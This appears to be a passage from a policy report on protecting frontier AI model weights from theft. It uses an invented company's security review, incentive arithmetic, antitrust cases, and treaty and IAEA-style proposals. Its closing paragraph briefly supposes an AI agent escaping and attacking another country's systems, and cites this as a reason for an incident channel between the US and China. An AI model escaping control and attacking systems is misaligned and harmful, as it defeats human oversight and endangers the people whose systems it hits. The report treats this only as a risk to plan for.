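| Guards let familiar staff skip the bag search at night | Moderate | 60 days | Reviewers watch a night shift without notice |

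The reviewers report the critical finding on the day they confirm it. Fenwick may correct factual errors in the draft report and remove details that would help an attacker, but it can't change a grade.

Fenwick then publishes a one-page summary that the reviewers have approved. It lists the attackers they considered, what they examined, and what they left out and why. It gives the number of findings in each grade and how many remain open, but doesn't mention the backup or the night shift.

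Six months later, three of the original reviewers return with two new colleagues. They test another 30 routes at random and find no faults. The reviewers would have had a 39 per cent chance of that result even if all 12 faulty routes were still open, so they also check all 85 job changes since the repair. They find that Fenwick removed the old access each time. The attackers fail to restore the backup.

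But the night guards are still waving people through. The reviewers raise the grade of that finding and report it to the directors, who ask the chief executive for a new date and a named person responsible for meeting it.

### How a review goes wrong

If Fenwick had written the scope of its review, it might have left out AI agents because another team was still redesigning their permissions. The exclusion would have sounded reasonable and involved no lie, but it could have undermined the review because systems often have mistakes while they are being redesigned. A report warrants suspicion if it gives no reasons for what it leaves out, or if it omits the parts of the company that have changed most since the last visit.

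Reviewers can also check documents instead of practice. Fenwick had a sound written rule about searching bags, and a team that read only the rule would have approved it. Financial auditors have had similar trouble. Brundage and colleagues report that the US audit regulator has repeatedly criticised box-ticking that can miss systemic problems.

A predictable schedule makes this worse, because the company has time to tidy its records and staff can learn what to say. One sign is a report that quotes many policies but never describes what happened when someone tried to break one. Another is that the reviewers interviewed only managers. Reviewers can guard against both by choosing the sample and the people to interview after they arrive.

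The clearest warning is a finding that recurs. Sometimes the repair is difficult, but the company may also have fixed the examples in the report without fixing the cause. If Fenwick had closed its 12 routes without changing the transfer process, new ones would have opened as more people changed jobs. The follow-up team should therefore look for new cases of the same fault as well as checking the old ones.

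Repeated findings put reviewers under pressure too, especially if they have other business with the company. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was partly judging work it had helped design. A reviewer in that position may be tempted to call a small improvement a success. Even without such a conflict, a reviewer can raise a grade too early, as INPO did with Peach Bottom before the shutdown.

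## What depends on a state or a treaty

The chief executive of the fictional Fenwick AI asked for a review and then paid for the repairs. A real chief executive might conclude that stronger security would cost the company more than it saved, and could well be right, because most of the harm from a theft may fall on other people.

### The company's interest and everyone else's

Suppose, again with invented figures, that Fenwick can spend an extra $300 million a year on security, which would cut the yearly chance of someone stealing its best model from 10 to 4 per cent. A theft would cost Fenwick $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $10 billion, for instance because criminals used the model for cyberattacks. On average, the extra security would save Fenwick $120 million a year and everyone else $600 million.

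| | Loss from a theft | Average saving per year | Saving minus what each pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenwick | $2 billion | $120 million | –$180 million |
| Everyone else | $10 billion | $600 million | $600 million |
| Together | $12 billion | $720 million | $420 million |

The extra security would bring more total benefit than it costs, but Fenwick would lose $180 million a year on it. Any leverage over Fenwick therefore has to be worth at least $180 million a year to the company to make the investment worthwhile for it.

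Nobody knows the real figures, and more security isn't always worth the money. If the same $300 million only cut the chance of theft from 2 to 1 per cent, it would reduce everyone's combined expected losses by $120 million, and Fenwick would be right to refuse.

Competition can widen the gap. Mitch and colleagues point out that a developer has less reason to invest in security if it thinks its rivals aren't doing so. Suppose $100 million of Fenwick's cost is business it loses to faster rivals because strict controls slow its researchers. If every rival had to adopt the same controls, most of that loss would disappear, and the gap would shrink to about $80 million.

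### How far private pressure can go

Insuring Fenwick's own $2 billion loss would not narrow the gap. The insurer could cut the premium by about $120 million once the company improved its security, but Fenwick would save that amount without insurance too, so the gap would stay at $180 million. The insurance would also have to cover harm to others, and Fenwick will only buy that cover if it expects to pay for such harm. In this example, making Fenwick liable for $3 billion of the $10 billion loss to others would be enough to close the gap. A court or legislature would have to impose that liability, and victims would still have to prove that the stolen model caused the damage.

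Cloud companies could require good security in their contracts with developers, who need a huge number of chips to train a frontier model. But Google runs its own data centres, and a cloud company that earns billions from a developer has little reason to stop serving that developer. The contracts might also cover only the computers and leave out, for example, staff vetting.

Large customers could make security a condition of buying. If Fenwick earns 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, contracts worth $900 million a year would supply the missing $180 million. Few buyers are that large, but governments may be. The US government already requires the cloud services it uses to be authorised under a programme called FedRAMP, and it can withdraw that authorisation. The rules are stricter for more sensitive systems.

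Mitch and colleagues suggest extending FedRAMP to AI developers. A developer could still give up federal business if the rules cost more than the contracts brought in. FedRAMP has also struggled to process applications, and some agencies have used unauthorised services while they waited.

### What payment cards show

The payment-card industry has gone furthest in enforcing security through contracts. Its standard, PCI DSS, has 12 requirements, and card companies and banks make merchants follow them as a condition of accepting cards. A merchant can use a different control if it shows that the control achieves the same objective.

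Banks and card companies can demand security from merchants because merchants depend on cards. They also have a reason to demand it, because they bear some of the cost of card fraud. But the likely victims of a stolen AI model, such as a hospital that criminals use it to attack, may have no contract with the developer.

Even so, the scanning tests that Mitch and colleagues cite show that strong leverage can get companies certified without making them secure. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested six of the services that check merchants' websites, using a mock online shop with 35 flaws they could switch on and off. None of the services fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines.

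The researchers then ran a simpler scan of 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one violation that should have made them fail. This shows that contracts can make a certificate valuable without making the checks behind it reliable. It doesn't show that thieves had broken into those sites, or how secure the sites would have been without the standard.

### Powers that only a state has

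Some of what a strong review system needs is beyond the reach of any private body.

| Power | Why a private body lacks it | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Compel a company to take part | A contract binds only those who sign it | Covers a developer that refuses to join |
| Punish a company that never agreed to the rules | A private body can expel a member, but it can't fine an outsider | Makes weak security more expensive |
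| Enter without consent | An uninvited inspector is trespassing | Allows visits the company did not choose |
| Share state secrets | Only a government can clear people to receive them | Gives reviewers warnings about particular spies |
| Protect reports from disclosure | A confidentiality agreement does not override a court order | Lets reviewers write frankly |
| Exempt cooperation from antitrust law | Competitors cannot exempt themselves | Lets them agree on rules and penalties |

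To deter a company, a penalty has to be larger than what the company saves by not complying, because it may not get caught. If inspectors had a 15 per cent chance each year of discovering that Fenwick lacked the extra protection, the fine would have to be at least $1.2 billion to outweigh the $180 million it saved. The EU's maximum fine would reach that amount for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. The regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied usually gave companies a chance to correct a fault before punishing them. A company that expects this may wait until inspectors find a fault before fixing it.

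Even when inspectors have a right of entry, the US Constitution generally requires them to get a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, except in a few closely regulated industries. Getting a warrant takes time, but the company can't decide whether the inspection happens or exclude its least secure building.

A law Congress passed in 2002 on critical infrastructure lets the government withhold from public records qualifying information that companies volunteer about their weaknesses. It also bars anyone from using that information directly in a civil suit without the company's consent. But the law covers only what companies give to the government, so a private reviewer's report to a developer's board would need separate protection. Too much secrecy could prevent victims from proving negligence. A narrower law could protect the reviewer's analysis while leaving the underlying facts,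 such as access logs, available to a court.

### When competitors agree on a rule

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without a detailed inquiry, but they tend to weigh the benefits and harms of technical standards. An agreement on which attackers every developer should be able to withstand would probably count as a technical standard, while an agreement to release models more slowly looks more like a limit on output.

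On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) over an alleged agreement of that kind. They filed in a federal court in northern California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

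The plaintiffs' main evidence is what the companies' leaders said on 12 September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to coordinate on slowing down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The complaint also cites a July statement signed by senior employees of several AI companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The signatories described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

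The plaintiffs object to private agreements that replace each company's own responsibility. They do not object to a company slowing its own work for safety reasons. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains.

The companies can reply that agreeing with an essay in public is not a binding deal. If the court finds an agreement, a good motive may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. This reasoning is a problem for developers who want to agree on a slower pace because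 racing is dangerous.

Amodei anticipated the difficulty and wrote that the government should mediate talks between the companies or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal rules but didn't think companies had to wait for an exemption before starting. Both could be right, because a company can hire reviewers and protect its own weights without consulting anyone, but it needs more legal certainty before joining its rivals in punishing a company with poor security.

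The White House accord doesn't settle the antitrust question. The text that The Western Journal quotes makes "every company" responsible for its own technology, and its four promises concern each company's own controls. That should lower the legal risk, but the agreement to meet and set common standards raises it. The president's signature might make federal prosecutors less likely to object, but it doesn't change the law or stop private plaintiffs from suing. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval of a joint scheme gave the companies no immunity.

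State attorneys general can bring antitrust cases too. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 26 has urged Congress to pass AI safety laws that don't shield the leading companies from competition. Cohere's complaint about SAFA shows why this matters, but it supports a narrow antitrust waiver better than it supports having none. Congress could allow developers to agree on minimum protections for model weights and warn each other about thieves, while forbidding any discussion of prices or release dates. It could also require the standards to be public and open to any company that meets them.

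### RAND's ranking of four options

Mitch and colleagues compare four ways for the United States to improve developers' security.

| Option | How it would work | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | Congress sets rules for high-risk models; officials inspect, attempt break-ins and impose penalties | High | High | High |
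| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet security standards to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, uses outside auditors and can withdraw a certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices and can ask for intelligence, testing and vetting | Low | Low | Low |

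These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on their case studies and interviews, not measurements of security. They think strict government rules may be warranted if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter arrangements if the risks are smaller.

The top rating assumes the government would run its programme well. Mitch and colleagues themselves cite an independent review that found the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years. Industry rules have gaps too. Another review found that the electricity industry's standards left out some recognised good practices.

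Industry certification gets a low rating on the assumption that companies would join mainly to protect their reputations. If customers or insurers also pressed them to join, certification could work better than a government programme with strong legal powers but few inspectors.

### What a treaty adds across borders

A national law has the same weakness as a company's own calculation if much of the harm falls abroad. Suppose only $2 billion of the $10 billion loss to others fell on people in Fenwick's country. The extra security would then save that country, including Fenwick, $240 million a year, less than its $300 million cost. A government that counted only its own citizens' losses would not require the extra security, even though it would save the world $720 million a year. If each government agrees to demand strong protection from its own developers, they can all be better off.

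Some treaties oblige states to protect something, as the nuclear material convention does, and leave each government to supervise its own companies. Others let inspectors verify what a state is doing, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does through the IAEA's safeguards inspections. Those inspectors could confirm that no uranium was missing from a site without learning whether its guards could stop a thief.

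A treaty to protect AI model weights could require each country to set a minimum security standard for its developers, arrange independent testing against it, and punish theft. But the attackers that AI developers fear most are governments' own intelligence services, so a state might sincerely promise to protect its own companies' weights while trying to steal another country's. The nuclear convention mostly avoids this difficulty because governments share an interest in keeping plutonium from terrorists.

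Verification would be harder still, because a foreign inspector who learned enough about a developer's defences to judge them would also know how to get past them. Governments are more likely to let inspectors count chips or confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model. Those checks could be valuable, but they wouldn't show whether anyone could steal the weights.

### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

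Sam Altman and others have suggested the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Most of these proposals focus on the agency's inspections, although some also include setting standards and sharing information about emergencies.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out one of the more detailed proposals. Countries would first regulate their own developers, with stricter rules for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. These rules would cover protection against theft and tighten as models became more capable. An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national systems and check that they worked. It would grow gradually out of the network of government testing institutes, starting with joint model tests and only later trying out inspections of data centres.

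A separate agreement on chips would give countries a reason to join, because only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield thinks this is feasible because few companies make them. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control. A registry would track the chips, and random audits would check that nobody had diverted them.

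The plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need vast, visible data centres. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much less persuasive if better algorithms reduced that need or if developers could spread training across many sites. A country that could make its own advanced chips would also have less to gain from joining. And a thief needs far fewer chips to run stolen weights than the developer needed to train them.

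Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, raises a political objection. Governments created the IAEA after the atomic bombs of the Second World War had made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious, but experts still disagree about when and how advanced AI might threaten global security. Wasil nevertheless thinks trusted inspectors could give governments useful information, but doubts that inspectors alone could make a powerful state comply.

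### Inspectors in hard cases

Iran's case shows that inspectors can find violations but depend on governments to punish them and to keep an agreement in force. After whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s, IAEA inspectors gathered evidence of violations. The agency could not punish Iran itself, so it reported the case to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Iran later agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The agreement took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew two years later, and the UN restored its sanctions in September 2025.

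The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger inspection powers, but a right to surprise inspections does little if nobody is willing to use it. A member that suspects another of breaking the chemical weapons treaty can request a "challenge inspection", which can begin within 12 hours of notification. No government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because they feared retaliation or the embarrassment of being wrong.

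The OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the treaty. Stricter measures required the Security Council's approval, and Russia, which supported Syria, could veto them. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but Wasil notes that the OPCW opened no official investigation. An AI agency that left punishment to the Security Council would face the same obstacle, because the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, both have vetoes.

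### The Paris text and talks with China

International commitments on AI are much weaker than any of these treaties. On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together, in Paris and by video, about 50 government leaders, company executives and researchers, who produced the Paris Call for AI security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts test them and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders.

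The liability promise could do the most to close the incentive gap, because a developer that had to pay for harm abroad would have more reason to prevent theft. The participants also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public database and to strengthen warnings about serious incidents. None of the reported commitments sets a standard for protecting model weights.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the seven companies that took part. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Such flexibility makes a text easier to sign, but makes it hard to tell when a country has broken a commitment. Britain plans to take up AI again when it leads the G20 in 2027.

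ABC Color did not list China among the governments attending. Chinese state media had already objected to Amodei's September proposal, which included slowing China's progress. China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026).

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel could help if an AI agent escaped and attacked systems in the other country, because officials could quickly explain that the attack was not deliberate. It would help less with theft, because a government whose spies had copied a model would have no reason to admit it.
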